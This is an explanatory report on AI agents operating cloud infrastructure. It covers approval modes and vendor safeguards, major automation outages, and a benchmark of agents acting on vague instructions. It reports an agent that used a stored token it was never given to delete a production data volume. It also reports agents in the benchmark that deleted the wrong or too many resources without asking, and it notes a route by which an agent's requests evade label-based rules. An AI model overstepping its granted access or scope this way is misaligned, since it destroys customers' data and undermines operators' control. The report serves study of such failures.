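# AI agents with access to cloud infrastructure: risks, incidents and safeguards

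## How cloud infrastructure is run by code, and how an agent gets access to it

Cloud infrastructure consists of the servers, databases, storage and networks that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The company's engineers create, resize and delete these resources by sending requests over the internet to the provider's control plane, the part of a cloud service that manages resources rather than storing orders or serving web pages. Each request is a few lines of text, so a program can send it as easily as a person can, and engineers have long written programs to do so.

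AI agents now send these requests too. An agent is a language model in a loop that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. To use the control plane, it needs a credential, which is a token, key or role that the cloud service accepts as permission to act. Companies give agents credentials because much of the work is tedious and some of it comes at night. When a service fails, an agent can read thousands of log lines, find the fault and restart the service. The same credential often allows much more than a restart, and agents have already deleted production databases, the live ones that customers use.

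### From a line of Terraform to a larger database

Many companies use infrastructure as code, which means they describe their servers, databases and networks in text files, and a tool such as Terraform creates the real resources from those files. With such tools, an engineer writes down the desired state, and the tool compares it with what exists and makes the changes needed to make them match (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, *RIVA*, 2026).

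Suppose an online shop's database has become slow. The shop's Terraform file has a block for the database, which includes the line `instance_class = "db.m5.large"`. `db.m5.large` is AWS's name for a machine with two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. An engineer changes `large` to `xlarge`, the name for a machine with twice as much of both, but so far this has changed only the text file.

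The engineer then runs `terraform plan`. Terraform looks up the identifier of the database the block refers to in its state file, which records which real resources belong to which lines of code. It gets that database's current settings from AWS and prints how they differ from the code. Here, it lists one resource to change, from the smaller machine to the larger. The engineer then runs `terraform apply` and types "yes" to confirm, unless they have turned that prompt off. Terraform sends AWS a request to modify the database, and AWS moves it to the larger machine, either at once or in the next maintenance window, with a short interruption.

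The same two commands can make much bigger changes, even when the edit to the text file looks just as small. AWS cannot switch on storage encryption for an existing database of this kind, so if the engineer sets that option to "true", Terraform plans to destroy the database and create a new, empty one. If the engineer removes a block from the file, Terraform plans to delete the resource. The state file matters just as much. If it goes missing, Terraform has no record of the existing resources and plans to build a second set. If someone loads the state file of a different system, Terraform plans to delete the resources in it that the code doesn't describe. The plan lists all of these changes, but somebody has to read it to catch a mistake.

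Live systems also come to differ from their description, which engineers call configuration drift. According to Abuzakuk and colleagues, the usual causes are bugs in the tools, automatic updates, and manual fixes that bypass the code in an emergency. If an engineer enlarged the shop's database by hand during a busy weekend without editing the file, on Monday Terraform would propose shrinking it again.

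The request to AWS names an operation and a target, and carries a signature made with the credential. AWS checks that the signature is valid and that the credential's permissions cover that operation on that target. It does not check the reason for the change, and the request has no field for one. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the hosting company Railway's interface as working the same way: the caller authenticates and names an operation, and the operation runs. When an agent used a customer's token to delete a production data volume, Railway's interface treated the request just as it would have treated one from an engineer's command line or an automated release.

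That arrangement always relied on whoever held the credential understanding what the command was for, which the check itself did not verify. Abdelwahab argues that agents weaken this assumption, because an agent works from an interpretation of its task and the interpretation can drift. In the Railway case, the agent decided on the deletion without being asked, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. People also make mistakes, such as typing commands into the wrong window, but they usually know that "production" and "staging" (the copy on which engineers try changes first) mean very different things, even where the interface treats them alike.

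### Kubernetes and the deployment pipeline

Terraform acts only when someone runs it, but Kubernetes, which keeps containers running, works continuously. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. An engineer declares, for example, that three copies of the shop's checkout program should exist, and if one crashes, Kubernetes starts another. Deleting a single container therefore does little harm, but deleting the declaration removes all three copies, and Kubernetes does not replace them. A namespace is a named group of such declarations, and one command can delete a namespace and everything in it.

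In a well-run company, engineers rarely run `terraform apply` on their own machines. They submit the edited file to a shared code repository as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on. A deployment pipeline, which is an automated sequence of steps, then runs tests, produces the plan and shows it to a reviewer. After someone accepts the proposal, the pipeline applies the plan, normally to staging before production. The pipeline has its own credential, which is often powerful because it must allow changes to everything the code describes.

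### The agent loop and its approval modes

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a query to the monitoring system. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. This pattern is commonly called ReAct, the name Abuzakuk and colleagues use, because it alternates between reasoning and acting. To deal with the slow database, an agent might query the processor load, find it at 100%, open the Terraform file, edit the line, run the plan and read the result.

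Each step an agent takes depends on the output of the previous one, which can be wrong. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested this by making a monitoring tool return empty text without an error message. A ReAct agent's success rate fell from 50% to 40% at detecting faults and from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating them, though its average over all tasks hardly changed (28.0% with working tools, 27.3% with a broken one). These figures are a poor guide to current agents because the agent used gpt-oss:120b, an open model from 2025. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the model, because an empty log looks the same whether the service is quiet or the log reader is broken.

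The surrounding program receives each command before it runs, so a person can step in at that point. Agents on developers' machines typically offer a range of approval modes. The strictest asks before every command, a middle mode runs a list of harmless commands freely and asks about the rest, and the most permissive runs everything without asking. When the agent uses an ordinary credential, the cloud provider cannot see which mode was in use or whether anyone read the command.

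Microsoft documents two modes for Azure SRE Agent, its agent for operating cloud systems (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. The mode determines whether the agent needs approval, while separate permissions determine whether it can reach a resource at all. Both must allow an action before the agent can take it. Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval.

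The agent-wide setting defaults to Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous and overrides the agent-wide one. So a customer who grants write permissions and leaves the plan's setting unchanged gets an agent that makes changes during an incident without asking. Microsoft recommends using Review for production incidents and watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching any trigger to Autonomous.

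### Three routes to the control plane

The most indirect route is for the agent to write code and leave the rest to the pipeline. It edits the Terraform file and opens a pull request, which requires no cloud credential. The employer can review the edited lines and the plan, and reject them, before anything changes. The provider sees a request from the pipeline, as with any other release, and has no sign that an agent wrote the change. Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent works partly this way, opening pull requests to fix code and holding back destructive operations until the user has reviewed them. AWS describes a longer chain, in which one agent investigates an incident and a coding agent turns its findings into a deployed fix. The protection this route gives depends on the pipeline's settings. If the agent can accept its own pull requests and the pipeline applies accepted changes automatically,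 the agent effectively has the pipeline's credential.

An agent can also run commands with a developer's own credentials. This takes no setup because a coding agent on a laptop can use the command-line tools already installed there, which read keys and tokens from files on the disk. The provider treats the agent's commands as the developer's, so its audit log records the developer's identity, and it refuses only what it would refuse the developer. The employer has the same log, plus any transcript the agent keeps on the laptop, if someone collects it. The main safeguard is the approval mode that the developer has chosen. The agent can also use credentials that the developer didn't have in mind, as in the Railway case, where it found a long-lived token stored on the machine and used it.

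The third route is through the cloud providers, which now offer their own hosted agents as well as tool servers for agents that customers bring. The tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server gives a model a list of operations it can call. AWS launched four such servers in preview in late 2025, and one of them can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. The agent sends its request to the MCP server, which verifies the user's signature, labels the request as having come through MCP, and forwards it to the relevant service. That service then checks the user's ordinary permissions.

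The label lets the employer write rules that treat the agent's requests differently from the developer's, which the developer's credential alone does not allow. AWS's examples include a rule that refuses every labelled request, and one that lets an agent read stored files but not delete them, even when the developer may do both. Customers who set up their rules early need to rewrite some of them. AWS used to have separate permissions for its MCP server, but it warns that these no longer have any effect, so old rules that denied access through them no longer block anything.

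Google Cloud has more than 50 managed MCP servers, makes all its services reachable through MCP by default, and records agents' actions in its audit logs. Customers can restrict this access. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* includes one rule that blocks all MCP tools and another that blocks every tool that isn't read-only. Sign-in is also improving, with AWS letting customers revoke the tokens that keep an application signed in, and Railway's server issuing short-lived tokens for the projects the user selects and leaving none on the disk.

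A fixed set of tools limits which operations an agent can call, but it doesn't ensure that the agent names the right database, and a single tool on AWS's server can run any AWS operation. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that a fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The labelling also has a gap, because the label marks the path a request took, not the kind of caller that sent it. If an agent skips the MCP server and runs the ordinary command-line tool with the same developer's credential, its request is unlabelled, and a rule based on the label lets it through.

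### What operations agents may diagnose and what they may change

All three large cloud providers now have agents that investigate outages, and these agents diagnose problems in much the same way. When an alarm fires, the agent reads logs, measurements and recent code changes, and reports a probable cause. The agents got permission to make repairs only later, and with more conditions.

AWS Ops Agent was called AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026. AWS ended its public preview on 30 March 2026, and for some months the agent could only read. On Kubernetes clusters, for example, AWS gave it a view-only role. On 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, customers could for the first time let the agent take "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform. By default, the agent can still read but not make changes. The audit log links each approval and each action to the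 person who approved it.

Three days later, Takayama (2026) tried the feature on two faults in a demonstration system, as described in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. To enable it, Takayama registered a role for the agent and turned actions on. For the first fault, a missing firewall rule in front of a database, the agent worked out the repair but could not carry it out because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. For the second, a missing network route, the agent asked for approval, received it, added the route and restored the application. According to AWS's documentation, which Takayama quotes, the agent refuses to delete resources even when its role permits deletion and the operator has approved it.

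AWS has expanded the product quickly since then. According to its *Document history*, the option to connect a whole organisation's accounts to the agent dates from November, and a guide to staged repair plans, which the operator can stop or roll back, dates from 2 December. AWS still says that a person must always approve the agent's proposal, which gives the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, before anything runs.

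Azure's agent can do more, though it starts with read-only permission and the customer has to grant anything further. Microsoft says of `az`, Azure's command-line tool, "If you can run it in az, your agent can run it too." Microsoft's list of write commands includes the one that assigns permissions to users and programs. In every mode, the agent never runs delete or remove commands, cannot access the service that stores passwords and keys, and respects locks that the customer has placed on resources. If the agent lacks a permission, it asks to use the user's permissions for that action. In AWS's design, by contrast, an operation outside the role's permissions fails even after approval. Customers can also connect Azure's agent to AWS and Google Cloud, where each provider's own permissions still apply.

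Google has been more cautious with agents that start work by themselves. In April 2026 it introduced background investigations in a private preview, and these make no changes to the customer's systems (Google Cloud, *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*). InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Google's database agent needs engineers' approval before it carries out fixes. However, *Gemini Cloud Assist*, a copy of Google's description on a third-party directory, states that the agent can create, update and delete resources where the customer has enabled "Agent Actions", a capability still in preview. If the copy is accurate, Google's preview allows deletions that AWS's and Microsoft's agents refuse.

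There is better evidence of what these agents can do than of how many companies let them do it. AWS brought its agent to one of its regions for US government customers in November 2026, and users, partners and AWS staff have contributed more than 100 add-on tools, so the product clearly has users. When AWS announced its two-agent chain, it reported that preview customers had cut the time to repair a fault by up to 75%, which is the best result, not the average. Smaller vendors promise more. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports a broadcast interview with an executive of NeuBird AI, whose new product puts an agent in charge of an incident and calls in people when it needs their judgment. The executive said it could roll out a security patch within seconds, under the customer's approval rules. This was a sales claim made at a trade show, and no customer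 figures support it.

None of this includes the agents that run on developers' laptops. They may well outnumber the hosted ones, but the providers' logs record their requests under the developers' names.

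## Major outages caused by automation without AI

Cloud companies caused large outages with valid, authorised requests well before AI agents could send such requests. Five of these outages are good case studies because the companies publicly explained what they had run and why nothing stopped it. In the Amazon S3, Atlassian and Google Cloud outages, people gave a working tool a wrong value or left one out. The Amazon DynamoDB and Azure outages were caused by faults in the software that carries out routine changes, although nobody had entered anything wrong.

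### Wrong values in working tools

On 28 February 2017, the team behind S3, AWS's file storage service, was investigating why S3's billing system had slowed down. At 9:37 am Pacific time, an authorised engineer following an established written procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended. The extra servers supported the index, which records where every stored file in the region is, and the subsystem that allocates space for new files.

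Both subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, during which S3 could not serve requests in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since, so the restart and data checks took longer than AWS expected. Customers could read and delete files normally by 1:18 pm and store new ones by 1:54 pm, 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update individual services' entries on its public status page because the page's administration console depended on S3.

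AWS mentions no check on how many servers the command would remove. Removing servers was routine, since S3's design assumes that parts of it will fail, but the tool set no minimum number that had to remain. After the outage, AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began auditing its other tools for similar gaps and brought forward work on splitting S3's index into smaller parts.

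Engineers at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, were already reviewing each other's scripts when the company had an outage in April 2022. Atlassian wanted to remove an app called Insight from some customers' sites, the workspaces that hold their Atlassian products and data. One team requested the removal and another carried it out. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* reports that the teams misunderstood each other, and the script ran with the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the app.

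According to Atlassian's review of the incident, the deletion interface accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and deleted whichever one the identifier referred to without warning which it was. Reviewers approved the script after checking which operation it called and how. The code worked as intended, but nobody had checked the identifiers passed to it.

The script could mark its targets for deletion, which left them recoverable, or delete them permanently. The engineers ran it in the permanent mode. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Atlassian confirmed the incident at 08:17, after the script had finished.

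Atlassian had backups, but some customers waited up to two weeks to get their sites back. In an August update, Atlassian (2022) said it would require every system to use soft deletes, which hide a resource for a set time before removing it, with a staged rollout and a tested way to roll back. It also set out to automate the restoration of many sites and products at once. By November, it had reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing to add a delay before sites are deleted.

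In early 2023, Google's staff set up a private cloud (a group of servers reserved for one customer) for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), they used an internal tool and followed the company's controls, but left one field blank. The system filled it with a default that Google did not know about, a fixed term of one year with automatic deletion at the end. The system deleted the private cloud more than a year after the mistake.

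UniSuper lost its Google private cloud in May 2024, when the cloud's term ended. Google notifies customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no notice. Google had created the private cloud with an internal tool. It replaced that tool with an automated process in late 2023, which prevented new mistakes of this kind but did not remove the existing cloud's end date.

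UniSuper's private cloud spanned two zones, which are separate locations within a region, and the deletion removed it from both. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports that the fund lost its primary and secondary infrastructure. A second zone protects against a power failure or a fire, but not against an instruction that covers both. UniSuper's backups survived because they were in a different Google service. The two companies explained the outage a week after it began, and TechSpot reports that UniSuper came back online on 15 May. Google corrected the deletion behaviour and manually checked all its customers' private clouds of this type for the same risk.

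Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a similar mistake. Microsoft had put the keys to the databases that hold Azure's access rules under a system that can replace keys on a timer, and had accidentally left automatic replacement on. When the system replaced the keys on 8 December 2025, Azure's gateway for management requests could no longer read the rules. The fault affected Azure's separate cloud in China first. Engineers identified the cause there more than five hours before the same failure began to affect customers of the US government cloud. They had discussed the risk to other clouds, but did not understand the fault well enough to prevent the second failure.

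### Faults in the automation itself

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS constantly and automatically updates these address records as it adds capacity and works around broken hardware. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that each DynamoDB address should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

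On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence that followed. The plan numbers here are invented to make it easier to follow:

1. The slow Enactor confirms that plan 10 is newer than the last plan applied, and starts working through the list of addresses.
2. While it is stuck retrying, the Planner writes many more plans, and a second Enactor quickly applies plan 50 to every address.
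3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than plan 50.
4. The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrites plan 50 with plan 10. Its check is now out of date.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 10, which is now the live plan, and the main address no longer leads anywhere.

AWS's clean-up process, meant to remove obsolete plans, deleted the one in use. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

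AWS engineers traced the fault to DNS within 50 minutes, and by 2:40 am, almost three hours after the failure began, customers could reach DynamoDB again. But the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it started. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a short lease on each one and must keep renewing it. Leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to re-establish so many at once that its attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers' existing servers kept running, but for hours new ones either failed to start or started without a working network connection. Automatic health checks then failed on some of these new servers and took healthy capacity out of service.

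AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, can lose when health checks fail.

In the Azure outage of 23 July 2026, a safety check approved the change that caused the outage. Microsoft wanted to repair an optical device in the fibre network of its West US region in California. Its automation first works out which devices a repair affects, then checks that at least one of the data centre's two redundant paths will stay available. A defect extended the repair to every optical device that carried traffic out of one data centre. Microsoft's later review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), places the defect in its "blast radius analysis system".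 Its preliminary review, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft*, had placed it in the "request conversion system", which may be another name for the same component.

The safety check examined each device separately and found the work safe. It did not evaluate the effect of taking all the devices out of service together, because Microsoft had not designed it for requests covering a whole data centre's devices. At 14:44 UTC, the automation withdrew the network routes, which tell other networks where to send traffic. Services inside West US could still reach one another, but the withdrawal disrupted traffic entering or leaving the region.

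Engineers took three hours to find the cause and start undoing the change. The physical links looked healthy, and the symptoms resembled a routing problem with outside networks. The repair had also stalled at the preparation stage, so engineers did not at first connect it with the failure. Meanwhile, an automated recovery system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but it depended on the connection the change had cut.

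The rollback began at 17:45 and finished at 18:26, according to the timeline in Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*. All Azure services had recovered by 19:41, 4 hours and 57 minutes after the outage started. Barua also tracked 19 services from other companies that reported trouble because of the outage, and 16 of them still had open incidents after Azure had recovered. Some Microsoft 365 users in North America also had problems, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage*. Microsoft said it would improve its validation and change-management procedures in response. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 was a separate event, which Microsoft traced to a dormant defect from a July update (Constantin 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

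Azure had already had an outage of this kind on 2 February 2026, when a routine job turned off anonymous access to some of Microsoft's own storage accounts. Out-of-date targeting data led the job to include accounts that Microsoft keeps open so that customers' virtual machines can download components from them. Microsoft began the rollout region by region, as its safe-deployment practices require. But according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the health checks for each region were also defective, and the error quickly spread across many regions. Microsoft took just over three hours to stop the job. When it reopened the accounts, the blocked work resumed all at once and overloaded another service, so full recovery took 12 hours.

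### What the checks examined

In all five main cases, the person or program had permission to make the request, and the system accepted it as well formed. Any existing checks examined something other than the damage the request would cause.

| Outage | Why the operation went ahead | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| S3, 2017 | An authorised engineer ran a command from the playbook | How many servers each subsystem would have left |
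| Atlassian, 2022 | Reviewers had approved the operation and the way the script called it | Whether each identifier belonged to an app or a site |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Staff followed the controls, and the tool accepted a blank field | The end date that the system had filled in |
| DynamoDB, 2025 | The plan was newer than the last one applied when the Enactor checked | Which plan was live when the clean-up deleted it |
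| Azure, 2026 | Each device passed the safety check separately | Whether any path would remain without all of them |

Engineers would call most of these outages wrong-scope errors, in which a legitimate operation affects more than its operator intended. The S3, Atlassian and Azure outages fit that description exactly. The other two fit it less well, because Google's staff configured the right private cloud but gave it the wrong lifespan, and the DynamoDB clean-up deleted a plan that really was old. In all five, the operator relied on a sign of safety that was usually reliable, such as a reviewed script or a recent plan, but the result was unsafe.

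These repairs all work regardless of what the operator meant. AWS's tool now blocks removals that would leave fewer servers than a fixed minimum, and Atlassian's soft deletes leave time to notice a mistake, whatever its cause. Such limits don't depend on the operator understanding the command, so a minimum capacity stops a bad removal by an agent as well as by a person, as long as the agent cannot change the minimum.

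These cases do not show how common such errors are, because they are famous failures and the accounts come largely from the companies responsible, which decide how much to disclose. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Better checks on commands would not prevent the cooling problems.

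### What would change with an agent as the operator

An agent could easily repeat the Atlassian deletion. If one team gave it a list of site identifiers and described them as app identifiers, the interface would accept them without a warning, as it did when the script submitted them. The agent could do the same damage at the speed of ordinary automation, since the script deleted all 883 sites before Atlassian had confirmed that anything was wrong.

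But an agent might also have caught the mistake by looking up every identifier before the deletion and reporting that the list contained sites. This check would be tedious for a human reviewer but would take a program only minutes. The agent would have had to make the check on its own initiative, or the team would have had to require it. An agent that simply trusted its instructions would have acted on the misunderstanding between the two teams.

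An agent could also repeat the S3 error, though probably for a different reason. It is less likely than a tired engineer to mistype a number, but it can misread a log and pick the wrong group of servers. An agent that writes a new command for each task also lacks a protection the S3 engineer had, since playbook commands have usually worked many times before. AWS's minimum-capacity rule protects against both kinds of error.

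In the UniSuper case, an agent filling in the same form could have left the same field blank, and it could not have looked up a default that Google did not know about. It would have had a better chance of catching the error during the year the end date was in place. With read-only access, an agent could have compared every private cloud's settings with its contract each week, provided the settings showed the date. Google did this kind of review by hand after the deletion. An ordinary script could do it too, once somebody knew which field to check, but an agent could notice an odd end date without being told to look for one.

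The DynamoDB failure was caused by a race condition between two programs, with no operator involved. Agents can make the same underlying mistake of acting on an old check. For example, an agent might confirm that a database is unused and ask for permission to delete it, and an engineer might approve the request an hour later. If another team has started using the database in the meantime, the approval is based on a fact that is no longer true. The remedy is to repeat the check immediately before the deletion, and to make the deletion fail if anything has changed.

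It also would not have mattered who requested the Azure repair, because Microsoft's software widened the scope after the request. An agent reviewing the list of affected devices before the routes changed might have questioned why repairing one device involved a whole data centre. A simple cap on the number of devices per repair would have caught the error more reliably.

Much of the lost time in these outages came after the original error, and it depended little on who or what was operating the system. S3 needed a restart that AWS had not performed at that scale for years, and AWS had no procedure for the expired server leases. An agent could perhaps have shortened the three-hour search for the cause of the Azure outage, since operations agents are best at reading logs and recent changes. But it would have started with the same evidence, including links that looked healthy and a repair that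 had apparently never begun. An agent running inside West US could also have lost its connection to the outside, along with everything else there.

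## How often agents act on the wrong target or too broadly

Atlassian's engineers deleted 883 customer sites after one team misunderstood another's request. Agents also take instructions from people, and these often leave out something the agent needs to know. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when this happens. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alarm. Each task is modelled on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

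In the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing, changed more than necessary, or did both 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. These rates depend heavily on the design of the tasks.

### One task in 32 wordings

One of the tasks is to delete a crashing pod, which is Kubernetes' term for a container or a small group of containers that run together. The pod's name and the wordings here are invented, but they follow the paper's scheme. The most explicit prompt might read "Delete the pod checkout-7f9 in the dev namespace, which keeps crashing." The other versions vary three things:

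- **Certainty of target (four levels).** The prompt gives the pod's full name, or something vaguer, down to "the broken one" when several pods fit that description.
- **Clarity of intent (four levels).** The prompt says "delete", or something vaguer, down to "checkout-7f9 is acting up again, can you deal with it?" The vaguer versions also hint that the system is live.
- **Blast radius (two levels).** The prompt places the deletion either on a contained development system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it.

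Each task has 32 prompts (4 × 4 × 2), for a total of 2,208. The researchers wrote each task's explicit prompt by hand and produced the other 31 mechanically by swapping phrases.

Only the wording changes between versions. The files and services stay the same, so the agent should always delete checkout-7f9 and leave everything else alone. After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state. If only checkout-7f9 is gone, the run is a safe success. If the agent deleted a neighbouring pod, it hit the wrong target. If it deleted the declaration behind the pod, which removes every copy of the checkout program, including the crashing one, it acted too broadly. A run can fail in both ways, and the paper calls either failure an overstep.

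When an agent changes nothing, a language model classifies the agent's last message as a question, a refusal, or a plan the agent never carried out. A human checker agreed with the model's label in 85 of 100 such cases and found seven others too unclear to label.

Ji and colleagues tested three models: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. They ran all three in OpenCode, an open-source agent program, and also ran Haiku in Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex. All five combinations had confirmation switched off, so no person saw a command before it ran.

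### What made the agents go wrong

The first column of figures gives the share of all runs in which the agent acted. The other three give shares of only those runs, so they measure how good the agent's actions were.

| What the wording changed | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from fully named to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
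| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius, from low to high | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets hurt performance by far the most. Some of the fall to 8.6% comes from the test design rather than a lack of skill. If four pods fit the description and only one is right, even a careful engineer who picks one will usually be wrong. The 59.5% is more worrying, because the agents went ahead in most runs even though the target was so vague that the sensible thing was to ask. According to Ji and colleagues, the logs show agents inferring a plausible target from what they found nearby and acting on it without checking.

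Naming the target helps a great deal, but it isn't enough. Even with the full name in the prompt, about a third of the actions overstepped, mostly by being too broad. (That figure covers all the wordings of intent, including the vague ones.)

The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs on a shared or production system compared with 65.5% on a contained one. These averages give more weight to DeepSeek-v4, the model that acted most readily, but weighting all five combinations equally yields a similarly small gap, about 56% compared with 58%. The stakes changed only in the prompt, while the environment stayed the same, so an agent that checked for signs of a production system would have found nothing new. The result therefore shows that a warning in the prompt has little effect, but not how an agent would behave on a system that is plainly live.

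### Whether asking prevents mistakes

How often an agent asked a question depended mostly on the model. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, whereas DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because there is then an obvious question to ask, such as "which of these pods do you mean?" High stakes don't prompt such an obvious question, and in Claude Code they raised the rate of asking only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

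How often the model asked the user a question also depended on the program it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's program but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's program gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, and they recommend choosing programs that have one.

The paper's own figures give that advice only limited support. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.6% of all runs in the program where it asked a lot and in 32.2% where it asked little. Its share of safe successes was lower where it asked a lot, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and silent stops rather than wrong actions. A question is still better than a silent stop because the user can answer it, but a tool for asking is a safeguard only if the agent uses it when it is about to guess wrong.

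### Where overreach was most common

The type of system mattered as much as the wording. Ji and colleagues sort the tasks into nine areas. In seven of them, the agent changes one bounded thing, such as a branch, a build folder or an entry in a task tracker, and it acted too broadly in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs, depending on the area. In the other two, the agent works on running systems, and it acted too broadly in 59.8% of runs for deployments and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe successes fell to 16.6% and 12.6%, respectively.

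According to the paper, this happens because the tasks involve shared settings. Suppose someone asks an agent to keep a test program's debug logs for a shorter time. If the retention setting covers every program that writes to the same store, the quickest edit also shortens how long the payment system's logs are kept. The agent has found the right program and done roughly what the user wanted, but it has changed far more than the user intended. A similar error occurred in Microsoft's network automation in July 2026, when a repair to one optical device extended to a whole data centre's devices.

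This result matters most for cloud infrastructure, but it is also one of the least reliable. The agents used real versions of simple tools such as git, but the researchers had to simulate heavier services, including Kubernetes, and the highest rates come from the areas that relied most on simulation. The paper also lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place but says in another that there are only three. Either way, the 77.2% figure comes from a few tasks, each repeated in 32 wordings.

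### Errors in the published figures

The paper's abstract states that 55.8–67.8% of runs cross a boundary, but according to the body, this is the share of *acted* runs, meaning those in which the agent did something. The paper's results by agent show that the body is right. The abstract therefore overstates the result considerably, because the agents did nothing in many runs.

| Agent program and model | Safe success | Overstep | Under-completion | Sum of the three | Overstep as share of acted runs |
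|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 69.2% | 116.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 61.5% | 119.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 38.3% | 121.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 115.3% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68.9% | 117.0% | 67.8% |

Dividing the oversteps by the runs in which the agent acted gives exactly the range in the abstract, so the body of the paper is right. As a share of all runs, oversteps range from 27.0% to 46.3%.

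The same figures have a second problem. The first three columns add up to between 115% and 121%, although by the paper's definitions each run can be in at most one of them. The under-completion column is probably wrong, because safe successes and oversteps together match the action rates that the paper reports separately. The numbers would fit if that column counted every run in which the agent failed to do the intended task, even if it did something else, but this is only a guess. No corrected version seems to have appeared. The main results don't depend on this column.

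### How far the results carry over

Two of the three models are their makers' small, cheap versions, and all three are well behind the best models of late 2026. The UnderSpecBench results don't show whether a stronger model would investigate more before acting or be more confident in its guess.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts the researchers chose, only a quarter of which name the target in full. Agents would overstep less often for an engineer who always pastes in the exact identifier, and more often for one who types "clean up the old stuff". Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower bound of sorts because real systems are richer and people check the agent's work. Those seem like reasons to expect fewer accidents in practice, so it is unclear what the rates are a lower bound on.

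Ji and colleagues also didn't give the prompts to human engineers, who guess too, especially late at night. Without that comparison, the benchmark can show that these agents are unsafe when given vague instructions and no supervision, but not that they are worse than the people they would replace.

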